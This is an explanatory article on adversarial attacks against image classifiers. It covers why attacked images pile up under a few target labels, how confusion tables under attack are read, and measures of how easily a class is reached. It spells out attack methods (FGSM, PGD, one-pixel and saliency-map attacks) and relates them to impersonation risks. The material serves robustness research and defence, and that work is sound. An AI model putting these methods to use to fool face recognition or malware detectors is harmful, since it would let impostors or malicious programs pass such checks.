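# Why adversarial examples pile up in a few target classes, and what this means for impersonation

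## Background: classifiers, attacks and the table of errors

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gives it the wrong label. Most research uses photographs and tracks one number, the share of altered pictures that the classifier still labels correctly. The pictures it gets wrong receive less attention, but they can be spread very unevenly over the wrong labels. In *Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis*, Medi, Grabinski and Keuper (2024) found that attacked pictures from many other classes in a standard set of small photographs piled up under the label "cat". Mislabelling a few pictures as cats is harmless, but it matters a good deal which label collects the errors when labels stand for a person or for permission to enter.

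### From pixels to a label

A digital picture is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, or three per pixel (red, green, blue) if it is in colour. A classifier turns that list into one raw score per class. The field's word for these raw scores is logits. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people treat as probabilities, and the classifier assigns the label with the highest one. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write this rule as

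$$C(x) = \arg\max_i F(x)_i$$

where $x$ is the picture and $F(x)_i$ is the probability for class $i$.

Suppose a classifier has only three classes and gives a picture of a cat the logits 2.0 for cat, 1.5 for deer and −1.0 for truck. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03. The classifier labels the picture "cat" because that logit is the highest, 0.5 above the one for "deer".

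Every possible picture can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The points that the classifier labels "cat" form the decision region of that class. An ordinary classifier has no label for "none of these", so the regions fill the whole space, and even random static lies in one of them. A region can contain many pictures that no person would put there. Two regions meet at a decision boundary, where the two highest scores tie. With more than two classes, a picture usually has several boundaries around it at different distances, and a small change in the right direction moves it across the nearest one.

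Three collections of pictures supply most of the evidence:

- MNIST holds grey 28×28-pixel images of handwritten digits, in ten classes.
- CIFAR-10, as Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes it, holds 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes of animals and vehicles, with 1,000 images per class for testing.
- ImageNet is far larger, with millions of images and hundreds of object categories in the yearly contest that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe; attack studies generally use a 1,000-class version.

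### What counts as an adversarial example

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They chose a wrong label $l$ in advance and looked for the smallest change $r$ to an image $x$ that made the classifier $f$ assign that label, so that $f(x+r) = l$. In their best-known figure, randomly chosen ImageNet pictures are all classified as "ostrich" after changes that a person can hardly see. This shows that a network can be made to assign the same label to very different images. Because they chose the label in advance, the figure isn't evidence that "ostrich" attracts errors, and another label might have required smaller changes.

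Later work mostly limits the size of the change and tests whether the attack succeeds within that limit. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an altered input $x'$ that the classifier mislabels and whose distance from the original $x$ is at most $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. The most common distance for images is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single number in the picture. The attacker may therefore alter every number, but none by more than $\epsilon$.

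A common budget on CIFAR-10 is $\epsilon = 8/255$. Image files store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to between 0 and 1, so 8/255 is eight steps on the original scale. An attack may change a red value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 such values, and the attack may change all of them at once.

How a study defines an adversarial example affects its count of errors by class. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, distinguish three definitions, in which the new label must differ from the old label, from the true class of the altered picture, or from the true class of the original. These nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and the change is small, but classifiers that resist attacks are often not very accurate. If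 one of them already labelled a deer as a cat before the attack, some studies will count that picture among the attacked inputs misclassified as cats and others will leave it out.

Real attackers have no reason to stay within an $\ell_\infty$ budget. Carlini and colleagues call an attacker model with this budget highly limited, but defend it by arguing that a classifier that fails even under this model will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

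### Any wrong label, or one in particular

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. Write $y$ for the true class, $\theta$ for the classifier's parameters and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the probability of the label in its last slot falls. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

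A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives one wrong label $t$ that the attacker chose beforehand, so the attacker solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, t).$$

The first formula moves the picture away from its true class without specifying which wrong class it should end up in, while the second moves it towards a chosen class. In both cases, the true class is the source class, and the wrong class the picture ends up in is the target class, whether or not the attacker chose it.

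Carlini and Wagner describe the untargeted attack as a shortcut that approximates running a targeted attack against every wrong label and keeping the closest result. If the approximation were exact, the label that an untargeted attack reached would show which boundary was nearest to the picture. Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025) rely on this idea in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* when they use the results of an untargeted attack to judge which classes lie close together. But the shortcut is often less accurate than the full search, so an untargeted attack can miss the nearest boundary.

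An attacker who insists on one label apparently has to change the image only slightly more than one who accepts any wrong label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured both changes by Euclidean distance and found that the difference shrinks as image resolution rises. The smaller the difference, the less an attacker who wants a particular label depends on that label being easy to reach.

### One step, and many steps

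The simplest attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for each number in the picture, whether increasing it would raise or lower the loss. FGSM uses only the sign and moves every number by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with $t$ and subtracts the step.

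According to the same paper, such tiny changes matter because they add up. If a score is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, and the weights have average size $m$, the step shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$. This shift can be large when $n$ is large, even though the budget per pixel stays fixed. In the example above, suppose that the lead of "cat" over "deer" depends on 3,072 inputs with weights of average size 0.01. A budget of 8/255 then shifts the lead by about 0.96, which is more than the half point that kept the picture in the cat region.

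Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller stride $\alpha$:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^k + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^k, y))\big).$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves any number outside the budget back to the budget's edge. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard test, starting each run from a random point within the budget. In later papers, "PGD-20" means PGD with twenty steps. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on the same picture, the runs ended at points far apart but with very similar losses. The similar losses are reassuring about how much damage the attack does, but they don't show whether the runs ended under the same label.

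Some of the answer to "which label?" is already in the formula. With the usual loss (cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the true class's probability), the gradient works out to

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j \ne y} p_j \,\big(\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y\big),$$

where $z_j$ is the logit of class $j$ and $p_j$ its current probability. Each term is the direction that raises a wrong class's score relative to the true one, and the weight on it is the probability that the wrong class already has. For the cat picture above, the direction towards "deer" gets about twelve times the weight of the direction towards "truck". So an untargeted attack of this kind tends to start off towards the runner-up, and the destination depends partly on the classifier and partly on the loss that the attacker chose to climb.

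Both methods need the gradient, so they require full access to the classifier. An attacker without that access can train a substitute model and attack it instead. The resulting adversarial examples often fool the original classifier too.

### Adversarial training

The main defence is to train on attacked pictures. At each training step an attack such as PGD alters the current batch of images, and the training procedure then adjusts the parameters so that the classifier gives the altered images their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues write the whole procedure as a contest between a minimum and a maximum:

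$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

The inner maximum is the untargeted attack described earlier. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the loss averaged over all the pictures. The formula has no term for which wrong label an attack reaches.

Adversarial training is partly effective. In the 2014 experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, training on FGSM examples cut a network's error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9% on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, which proved much harder, the 2017 network of Mądry's group correctly labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images and 45.8% of those altered by PGD-20 with a budget of 8/255. The group also found that small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned the same label to every image.

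Defences have improved a lot since then. The strongest CIFAR-10 model that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists at this budget correctly classifies 93.6% of untouched images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. It therefore misclassifies nearly 2,500 of the 10,000 test images under attack, including about 640 that it gets wrong even without one. Bunzel notes that papers on robust classifiers normally report these two percentages.

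### The table of errors

A confusion matrix under attack shows where those 2,500 images went. It is a table of attacked inputs, with the true classes as rows and the predicted classes as columns. The invented example below uses the three classes from before, with 100 attacked pictures of each.

| True class | Labelled "cat" | Labelled "deer" | Labelled "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 60 | 25 | 15 |
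| Deer | 45 | 40 | 15 |
| Truck | 25 | 5 | 70 |

Each row shows how the classifier labels pictures of one true class. Of the 100 deer, 40 are labeled "deer", 45 "cat" and 15 "truck". Each column shows the true classes of all the pictures given one label. The "cat" column holds 60 real cats, 45 deer and 25 trucks, so more than half of the pictures this classifier labels "cat" under attack are not cats.

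The diagonal (60, 40, 70) counts the pictures that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. Robust accuracy, the usual score, is the sum of the diagonal divided by the number of pictures, which here is 170 out of 300, or 57%. It doesn't measure how the errors are spread over the other cells. If the errors in each row fell equally on the two wrong labels, the deer row would read 30, 40, 30, and the diagonal and the robust accuracy would stay the same. But the "cat" column would hold 45 false cats instead of 70, and the "truck" column would have the most errors, with 50.

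Reporting accuracy for each class gives information only about the rows of the table. Zhi and colleagues report robust accuracies of 71.9% for ships and 21.2% for cats on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, a difference that an average would hide. Both figures come from the diagonal, so the cat figure shows how many cats the model misclassifies under attack, but not how many other images it labels as cats. Medi and colleagues remarked that researchers had made little effort to find out which classes receive the errors. Later sections cover measures that use the columns.

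The full tables that exist show different patterns. Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, drew them for six datasets, including all three above, and found them roughly symmetric about the diagonal, so cats are mistaken for dogs about as often as dogs are mistaken for cats. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) also describes a largely symmetric table, averaged over many robust CIFAR-10 models. Under perfect symmetry, a class would gain exactly as many pictures as it lost. The table in Medi and colleagues, also for CIFAR-10, instead has a bright vertical stripe at "cat", while the class with the fewest correct answers is "deer". *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025), which studies images with many wavelengths per pixel, reports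 that errors from many classes concentrate in a single one, such as "Meadows", but finds no such dominant class in ordinary photographs.

How much this matters depends on the labels. Carlini and colleagues point out that the defender of a malware detector may care only about the cell for malicious programs classified as benign, and not about the opposite mistake. In a face recognition system, each column can represent a person whom someone else might want to impersonate. The questions are therefore which columns fill up under attack, why those columns do, and who is harmed as a result.

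## Being easy to leave and being easy to reach are different properties

A class can be weak in two ways. Source-class vulnerability is how easily an attack can get pictures of that class misclassified, and the rows of the error table show it. The columns show target-class vulnerability, which is how easily an attack can get pictures of other classes misclassified as that class.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give a formal version that starts from single pairs of classes. For a source class $i$ and a target class $j$, they define

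$$\mathrm{Risk}_\epsilon^{i\to j} = \Pr_{x\sim\mu_i}\{\text{some } x' \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of } x \text{ has } f(x')=j\},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the distribution of pictures of class $i$ and $f$ is the classifier. This is the share of class-$i$ pictures that an attacker could turn into $j$ within the budget. The target-class vulnerability of $j$ is the average over the other $m-1$ classes:

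$$\mathrm{Risk}_\epsilon^{j} = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{Risk}_\epsilon^{i\to j}.$$

Every source class has equal weight, so a class doesn't look easy to reach merely because the data contain many pictures of its neighbours.

The matching quantity for a source class, $S_i$, is the share of its pictures that have any wrong label within the budget. It is at least as large as the largest single risk out of $i$, and no larger than the sum of those risks:

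$$\max_{j\neq i}\mathrm{Risk}_\epsilon^{i\to j} \;\le\; S_i \;\le\; \sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{Risk}_\epsilon^{i\to j}.$$

For "cat", $S_i$ depends on the risks from cat to other classes, while target-class vulnerability depends on the risks from other classes to cat. The two measures share no source-target pairs, so neither determines the other.

A one-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose a classifier computes a single number for each picture and labels it "cat" if the number is below zero and "dog" if it is above. All the cat pictures are at −1, all the dog pictures are at +5, and an attacker can shift the number by up to 2. The attacker can then turn any "cat" into a "dog", but can't turn a "dog" into a "cat". This makes "cat" easy to leave and hard to reach, and "dog" hard to leave and easy to reach, even though the two classes share one boundary.

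The two properties are still linked across classes. With only two labels, as in the malware detector that Carlini and colleagues discuss, leaving one class means reaching the other. With more labels, an untargeted attack moves each misclassified picture from one class to another, so total losses equal total gains, and the classes cannot all be easy to leave and hard to reach. Targeted tests don't have this limit, because an attacker can try the same picture against every wrong label and succeed several times.

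### Three patterns with the same accuracy

Each hypothetical table below shows an untargeted attack on 100 pictures from each of four classes. In every table, the classifier labels 60 pictures from each class correctly and mislabels 40, so the tables differ only in which wrong labels it assigns.

In the first table, neighbours swap errors:

| True class | "Cat" | "Dog" | "Car" | "Truck" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
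| Cat | 60 | 36 | 2 | 2 |
| Dog | 36 | 60 | 2 | 2 |
| Car | 2 | 2 | 60 | 36 |
| Truck | 2 | 2 | 36 | 60 |

The table is symmetric about the diagonal, and every column receives 40 wrong pictures.

The second table has a one-way flow, or directional confusion, from dog to cat:

| True class | "Cat" | "Dog" | "Car" | "Truck" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 60 | 4 | 18 | 18 |
| Dog | 30 | 60 | 5 | 5 |
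| Car | 5 | 18 | 60 | 17 |
| Truck | 5 | 18 | 17 | 60 |

Thirty dog pictures are misclassified as cats, but only four cat pictures are misclassified as dogs. Every column still receives 40 wrong pictures, as before. This asymmetry does not show up in the row or column totals and can only be found by comparing a cell with its mirror image across the diagonal.

In the third table, "cat" is an attack sink:

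| True class | "Cat" | "Dog" | "Car" | "Truck" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 60 | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Dog | 34 | 60 | 3 | 3 |
| Car | 34 | 3 | 60 | 3 |
| Truck | 34 | 3 | 3 | 60 |

The "cat" column contains 102 of the 160 errors, with equal numbers from each of the other three classes. An even spread would put 40 errors in that column. Cat images are no easier to push out of their class than images from the other classes in this table.

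The word "sink" has another meaning in the literature. In *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Benz, Zhang and colleagues used "sink class" for the class the attacker chooses as the destination. They build one fixed perturbation that makes a model classify pictures from a chosen source class as the sink class, while affecting its classification of other pictures as little as possible. They avoided the usual term "target class" because their attack also targets the source class.

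In that setting, the sink's column fills because the attacker aimed at it. On CIFAR-10, with one common network and source–sink pairs picked at random, the perturbations moved an average of 78.6% of the chosen source class into the sink, along with 18.8% of the images from other classes. Evidence for an attack sink in the sense used here has to come from a test that favours no class, either an untargeted attack or targeted attacks on every class in turn.

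### Cases that strain the definitions

If a class loses 80 of its 100 pictures under attack and gains 80 from other classes, its net change is zero, and the classifier uses its label exactly as often as it should. Subtracting losses from gains would make this class look safe, even though it is vulnerable in both directions. If the 80 pictures it gains come from several classes and exceed an even share, it is also an attack sink. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) describes such classes. Its error tables are roughly symmetric, and certain classes appear more often than the rest as both the start and the destination of successful attacks. Closeness to several other classes would produce this pattern. On CIFAR-10, Zhi and colleagues place "cat" near dog, bird and deer and far from automobile and truck, so small changes can move a cat picture into several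 other classes, and the reverse is probably also true.

A column can also fill from a single source. With ten classes, suppose that 90% of dogs can become cats and that no picture from the other eight classes can. The average risk for "cat" is then 0.9/9 = 0.1, the same as if 10% of each of the nine other classes could become cats. The first case is directional confusion, not an attack sink, because an attack sink by definition needs several sources. $\mathrm{Risk}_\epsilon^j$ alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

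Real tables can fall in between. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image*, for example, errors pile up under "Meadows", but a disproportionate share of them come from "Bare soil". A reasonable check is to remove the largest source and see whether the column still has more than an even share of the remaining errors. If it doesn't, the finding is mostly about one pair of classes.

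Some classes attract errors even without an attack. The formal definition of risk includes these errors because an unchanged picture is within any budget, and at $\epsilon = 0$ the risk equals the ordinary confusion rate. The attack therefore adds $\mathrm{Risk}_\epsilon^{i\to j} - \mathrm{Risk}_0^{i\to j}$. If 15% of deer can pass as cats unchanged and 45% can within the budget, the attack adds 30 percentage points. "Meadows" seems to be one of these classes, because the hyperspectral study describes the concentration as "amplified under adversarial perturbations", which implies that some of it was already there.

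Another way to handle such errors is to attack only the pictures that the classifier gets right, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do when they calculate success rates. This removes the errors the classifier made before the attack, but not its tendency to make them. A picture of a deer that the classifier almost labeled "cat" stays in the test and will probably be among the first to be misclassified under attack.

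### The digits that were easy to leave and hard to reach

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, introduced the distinction with an experiment on LeNet, an early convolutional network, trained on MNIST. Their attack is targeted and has no $\ell_\infty$ budget: it changes a few pixels a lot. It works as follows:

1. Compute how each class's score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter.
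2. For each pair of pixels, add up the effect on the target's score (call it $\alpha$) and the effect on the sum of all other scores ($\beta$). Keep only pairs with $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta < 0$, and choose the one with the largest $-\alpha\beta$. The resulting ranking of pixels is a saliency map.
3. Set both pixels to full brightness and start again, until the network gives the target label or the attack has changed 14.5% of the 784 pixels.

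The first trial used one picture of each digit and no limit on the number of changed pixels. The attack succeeded in all 90 cases, turning each picture into each of the nine other digits. The main experiment used three sets of 10,000 pictures, drawn from the training, validation and test data. The group tried to turn every picture into each of the nine wrong digits, making 270,000 attempts in all. Of these, 97.10% succeeded, and the successful attacks changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32.

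Papernot and colleagues then split the 90,000 attempts on the test set by class pair. Reading along the rows, they found that 1, 7 and 9 were easy to start from and that 0, 2 and 8 were hard. Reading down the columns, they found 0, 8 and 9 easy to make and 1 and 7 "very hard to make". Put together, the two lists give:

| | Easy to reach | Hard to reach | On neither list as a target |
|---|---|---|---|
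| Easy to leave | 9 | 1, 7 | – |
| Hard to leave | 0, 8 | – | 2 |

Neither property implies the other, since 0 and 8 are vulnerable in one way but not the other, and 1 and 7 show the reverse pattern. The properties aren't simply opposites either, because the digit 9 is vulnerable both ways.

Attacks on the "very hard" targets, 1 and 7, still usually succeeded. Only about 2,650 of the 90,000 attempts on the test set failed, so even if every failure had involved 1 or 7 as the target, roughly 85% of the attempts on those two digits would have worked. Attacks targeting 1 had the lowest success rates, and those that succeeded also needed the most changed pixels.

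The attack itself may explain part of the pattern. It could only brighten pixels, which adds ink, and adding ink seems to turn a 1 into an 8 more easily than an 8 into a 1. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, at least for the digit 1. In *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018) used FGSM, which can also darken pixels, and it pushed 99.5% of 1s out of their class while turning very few other digits into 1s.

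Papernot's group also followed the class probabilities during the attacks and found that difficult pairs needed more changes before the picture left its source class. Once it had left, the remaining effort to reach the target was similar for all pairs. They connected this with the network's greater confidence in some source classes, but that can't explain why the same source is harder to turn into a 1 than into an 8. The likely reason is that the saliency map selects different pixels for each target, so the number of changes needed to leave the source also depends on the target. The attack therefore doesn't cleanly measure leaving on its own, and it makes sense that the group went on to define a hardness score for ordered pairs of classes.

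### One pixel, and a mostly symmetric table

The results were different on CIFAR-10. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) changed a single pixel, which could take any colour. They searched for the change by differential evolution, a trial-and-error method that needs the classifier's output probabilities but not its gradients. The search starts from 400 candidate changes, each a position and a colour. It then combines candidates into 400 new ones, keeps the better of each old and new pair, and repeats for up to 100 rounds.

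The group attacked three networks with 500 pictures each, trying to get every picture classified as each of the nine wrong classes. Between 17% and 23% of the attempts succeeded, so a picture could reach about two wrong classes on average. The classes it could reach depended strongly on its true class. For example, the attacks often got cats classified as dogs but hardly ever as automobiles.

The tables for all three networks were roughly symmetric, and Su and colleagues concluded that a class that is vulnerable as a source is probably about as vulnerable as a target. The two properties still need separate terms because there were exceptions. On one network, Network in Network, "ship" was easy to leave but hard to reach, and on another, "deer" broke the symmetry. In a second experiment, on cleaner pictures, ships often became airplanes but airplanes seldom became ships.

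Su and colleagues suggest that the shape of the regions causes this. Pictures in a wide region can lie far from the boundary, which makes them hard to push out. In a long, thin region, pictures lie close to the boundary and are easy to push out, while pictures from outside are hard to push in. This is the same as the one-dimensional example, except that a thin region is also a small target.

The exceptions differed between networks, which suggests that they come from the trained network rather than from ships or deer as such. They could also be partly noise. The targeted and untargeted versions of the second experiment each produced fewer than 200 successful attacks per network. That is an average of one or two for each of the 90 pairs of classes, so an imbalance in a single pair can be based on very few pictures.

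A later one-pixel study supports this caution. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, trained networks of the same three designs and named the classes that stood out in each direction:

| Network | Hard to leave | Hard to reach |
|---|---|---|
| AllConv | Truck | Bird |
| Network in Network | Truck | Truck |
| VGG-16 | Automobile | Ship |

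The two columns agree for only one network. "Ship" is again hard to reach, but on a different network design from the one where Su and colleagues found this. The evidence that the two properties differ is therefore more consistent than the evidence about which classes show the difference.

Recent targeted attacks show larger and more stable differences between target classes. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports attacks prepared on CLIP, a model that links images to text, and then tried on other networks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, attacks aimed at "bicycle" succeeded 85% to 96% of the time across five networks, while those aimed at "road" succeeded 15% to 27% of the time. The paper's explanation is that networks recognise some classes by colours or other coarse features that a small perturbation can hardly imitate. "Road" was the hardest of the five listed targets on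 every network, unlike the shifting exceptions in the one-pixel studies. But all the attacks were prepared on CLIP, so some of that agreement may reflect what CLIP can imitate rather than how easily an attacker with full access to a network could reach the class.

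## How to measure how easily a class is reached

An attack on a test set produces a table of counts. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of pictures of true class $i$ that the classifier labels $j$ under attack, $n_i$ the number of pictures of class $i$ in the test set, and $m$ the number of classes. The share of class $i$ labeled $j$ is $q_{ij} = n_{ij}/n_i$. Target-class vulnerability has to be computed from column $j$, but several reasonable ways of reducing a column to one number can rank the same classes differently.

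### Scores from an untargeted attack

The Class False Positive Score (CFPS), which Medi and colleagues introduced, divides the errors in one column by all the errors in the table:

$$\mathrm{CFPS}_j = \frac{\sum_{i\neq j} n_{ij}}{E}, \qquad E = \sum_{k}\sum_{i\neq k} n_{ik}.$$

The score of class $j$ is the probability that a misclassified picture gets the label $j$. The scores of all classes add up to 1. In the last four-class table above, where "cat" was an attack sink, the score of "cat" is 102/160, or 0.64.

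With ten classes, an even spread gives each class a score of about 0.1. The exact value differs a little from class to class, because a class can't collect its own pictures. If $E_j$ is the number of errors made on pictures of class $j$, an even spread gives

$$\frac{E - E_j}{(m-1)\,E}.$$

In the extreme case where the attack succeeds only on images of cats, "cat" must score 0 and each of the other nine classes would score 0.11.

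Medi and colleagues present CFPS as a complement to class-wise accuracy, which they define unusually. For "cat", their formula counts a picture as correct if it is a cat labelled "cat" or a non-cat given any other label. With ten equal classes, a classifier that missed every cat and produced no false ones would still score 0.9, because the missed cats are only a tenth of all test pictures. The plain share of cats labelled "cat" complements CFPS better, because their formula mixes the row and the column.

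CFPS starts from the errors. One can also start from the pictures that don't belong to the class:

$$R_j = \frac{\sum_{i\neq j} n_{ij}}{\sum_{i\neq j} n_i}.$$

Of all attacked pictures that are not cats, this is the share that pass as cats. If the classes are equally large, the two scores are related by

$$R_j = \mathrm{CFPS}_j \times \frac{m}{m-1} \times (\text{overall error rate}).$$

With ten classes and a CFPS of 0.3, $R_j$ is 30% if the classifier gets 90% of the pictures wrong, but only 10% if it gets 30% wrong.

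$R_j$ still understates how many pictures could reach the class. An untargeted attack leaves each picture with only one label, so a picture of a deer that could have become either a cat or a horse counts toward only one of those classes.

For directional confusion between two classes, the natural score is the difference between a cell and its mirror image:

$$\Delta(a,b) = q_{ab} - q_{ba}.$$

*Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) uses this index, without any attack, on a model that names the emotion shown in a video clip. The index runs from −1 to 1. In the four-class table with the one-way flow, $\Delta(\text{dog},\text{cat})$ is 0.30 − 0.04 = 0.26. A value near zero can mean either that many examples move in both directions or that none do, so it makes sense to print both shares next to it.

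The same idea extends to a whole table. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026), which compares human and machine vision, sets the diagonal of the table of shares to zero, calls the result $C_0$, and computes

$$A = \frac{\|C_0 - C_0^{\top}\|_F}{\|C_0\|_F},$$

where $C_0^{\top}$ is the table with rows and columns swapped and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared cells. $A$ is 0 for a symmetric table and $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, if every flow goes one way only. The same work also counts how many pairs of classes are asymmetric. Its threshold for this count is $10^{-12}$, far less than one picture, so any difference at all makes a pair asymmetric.

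$A$ is not useful for finding sinks. It is 0.97 for the four-class table with the one-way flow, where every column received the same number of errors, but only 0.80 for the table in which "cat" was a sink.

To describe how concentrated the errors are overall, one can compute the effective number of target classes:

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j \mathrm{CFPS}_j^2}.$$

If $k$ classes share all the errors equally, $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is $k$. Ecologists use the same formula to count species, and economists use it to count the firms that matter in a market. The three four-class tables give 4.0, 4.0 and 2.2. In the first table, neighbours swapped errors, so nearly all of each class's errors went to one neighbour. $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ doesn't reflect this because it uses only the column totals. Applying the formula to a single row gives the effective number of destinations for one source class,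 which is 1.2 in the first table.

### A worked example with handwritten digits

Wei and colleagues published a full table for the 10,000 MNIST test digits under untargeted FGSM with a step of 0.2, a fifth of the range from black to white. Each of their cells is a share $q_{ij}$, so adding up a column without its diagonal cell weights the ten source digits equally. For digit 8 the nine shares are 0.082, 0.524, 0.208, 0.093, 0.571, 0.341, 0.307, 0.385 and 0.168, which add up to 2.679. All ten columns together add up to 9.022, and 2.679/9.022 is 29.7%. The full results are:

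| Digit | Share pushed out of its class | Column sum | Share of all errors received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 84.2% | 2.679 | 29.7% |
| 5 | 86.5% | 2.175 | 24.1% |
| 2 | 77.1% | 1.702 | 18.9% |
| 7 | 88.3% | 0.510 | 5.7% |
| 9 | 99.1% | 0.453 | 5.0% |
| 4 | 95.2% | 0.449 | 5.0% |
| 3 | 82.2% | 0.415 | 4.6% |
| 0 | 94.2% | 0.273 | 3.0% |
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.243 | 2.7% |
| 6 | 95.9% | 0.123 | 1.4% |

Digits 8, 5 and 2 receive the most errors, 73% between them, and the effective number of targets is 5.2 out of 10. These three are also among the four digits whose images are hardest to push out of their class.

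Almost a third of digit 5's column comes from zeros, because 69.1% of all zeros become fives, so it needs the check from the previous section, which is to drop the largest source and recompute. Without the zeros, digit 5 still receives 18.4% of the remaining errors, well above an even share of about 10%. Digit 8 receives 26.1% without the fours, and digit 2 receives 17.0% without the nines. All three digits therefore count as attack sinks on this network and under this attack.

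Many flows go mostly one way. The attack turns 69.1% of zeros into fives but only 4.7% of fives into zeros, and 52.4% of ones into eights but only 3.3% of eights into ones. The asymmetry score $A$ for the whole table is 1.10. The flow between the two biggest sinks is almost even, however, with 34.1% of fives becoming eights and 38.0% of eights becoming fives.

Source digits also differ in how widely their errors spread across other classes. The effective number of destination classes is 1.8 for zeros and 4.9 for sixes, although the attack causes the model to misclassify about 95% of each.

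With equal weights, $R_j$ for digit 8 is 2.679/9 = 29.8%. This is almost the same as its CFPS only because the overall error rate happens to be 90.2%, and the two scores are equal when that rate is 90%. When Wei and colleagues reduced the step to 0.05, fewer than 35% of the pictures of any digit were misclassified. If digit 8 had kept its 30% share of the errors at that step, fewer than 12% of the pictures of other digits would have been classified as eights.

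### Scores from targeted attacks

In targeted attacks, the labels don't compete for each picture. If $s_{ij}(\epsilon)$ is the share of attempts from $i$ to $j$ that succeed within the budget, the score for the target is the average over the sources:

$$S_j(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i\neq j} s_{ij}(\epsilon).$$

This estimates the targeted risk $\mathrm{Risk}^j_\epsilon$ that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues defined. The estimate tends to be too low because an attack can miss altered versions that exist.

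Their own experiments use a slightly different score. For each target $j$ they collect a pool $\mathcal{N}_j$ of pictures that neither belong to $j$ nor already carry the label $j$, and compute

$$\mathrm{ASR}_j = \frac{\text{pictures in } \mathcal{N}_j \text{ that the attack turns into } j}{|\mathcal{N}_j|}.$$

Using this pool excludes errors that were there before the attack. The group plots this score against the size of the change and finds the smallest change at which 90% of the pool reaches the target. They plot single targets and also summarise the results for the average target and the hardest one. The hardest target is the attacker's worst case, but a defender looking for a sink needs the results for the easiest target.

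Wei and colleagues also ran a targeted attack on MNIST, the saliency-map method that Papernot's group had used on LeNet, with a limit of 15% of the pixels. Averaged over the nine sources, the success rates were:

| Target digit | 2 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 66% | 48% | 45% | 39% | 20% | 20% | 16% | 10% | 2% | 1% |

This ranking differs from the untargeted one. Digit 5 drops from second place to the middle of the list, and digit 3, which received under 5% of the untargeted errors, is now a fairly easy target. Digits 8 and 2 are near the top in both rankings, and 1, 6 and 0 are near the bottom. Part of the difference probably comes from how the attacks change the image rather than from whether they aim at a target class, because FGSM alters every pixel a little, while the saliency-map method alters a few pixels completely.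 Separating these effects would require running the same attack with and without a target.

More worryingly, these results differ from those of the earlier LeNet experiment, in which nearly the same method succeeded in 97% of attempts and 0 was among the easiest digits to make. In Wei and colleagues' table, 0 is the hardest. The results evidently depend heavily on the network and the details of the attack, so a score for "the digit 0" means little unless both are specified.

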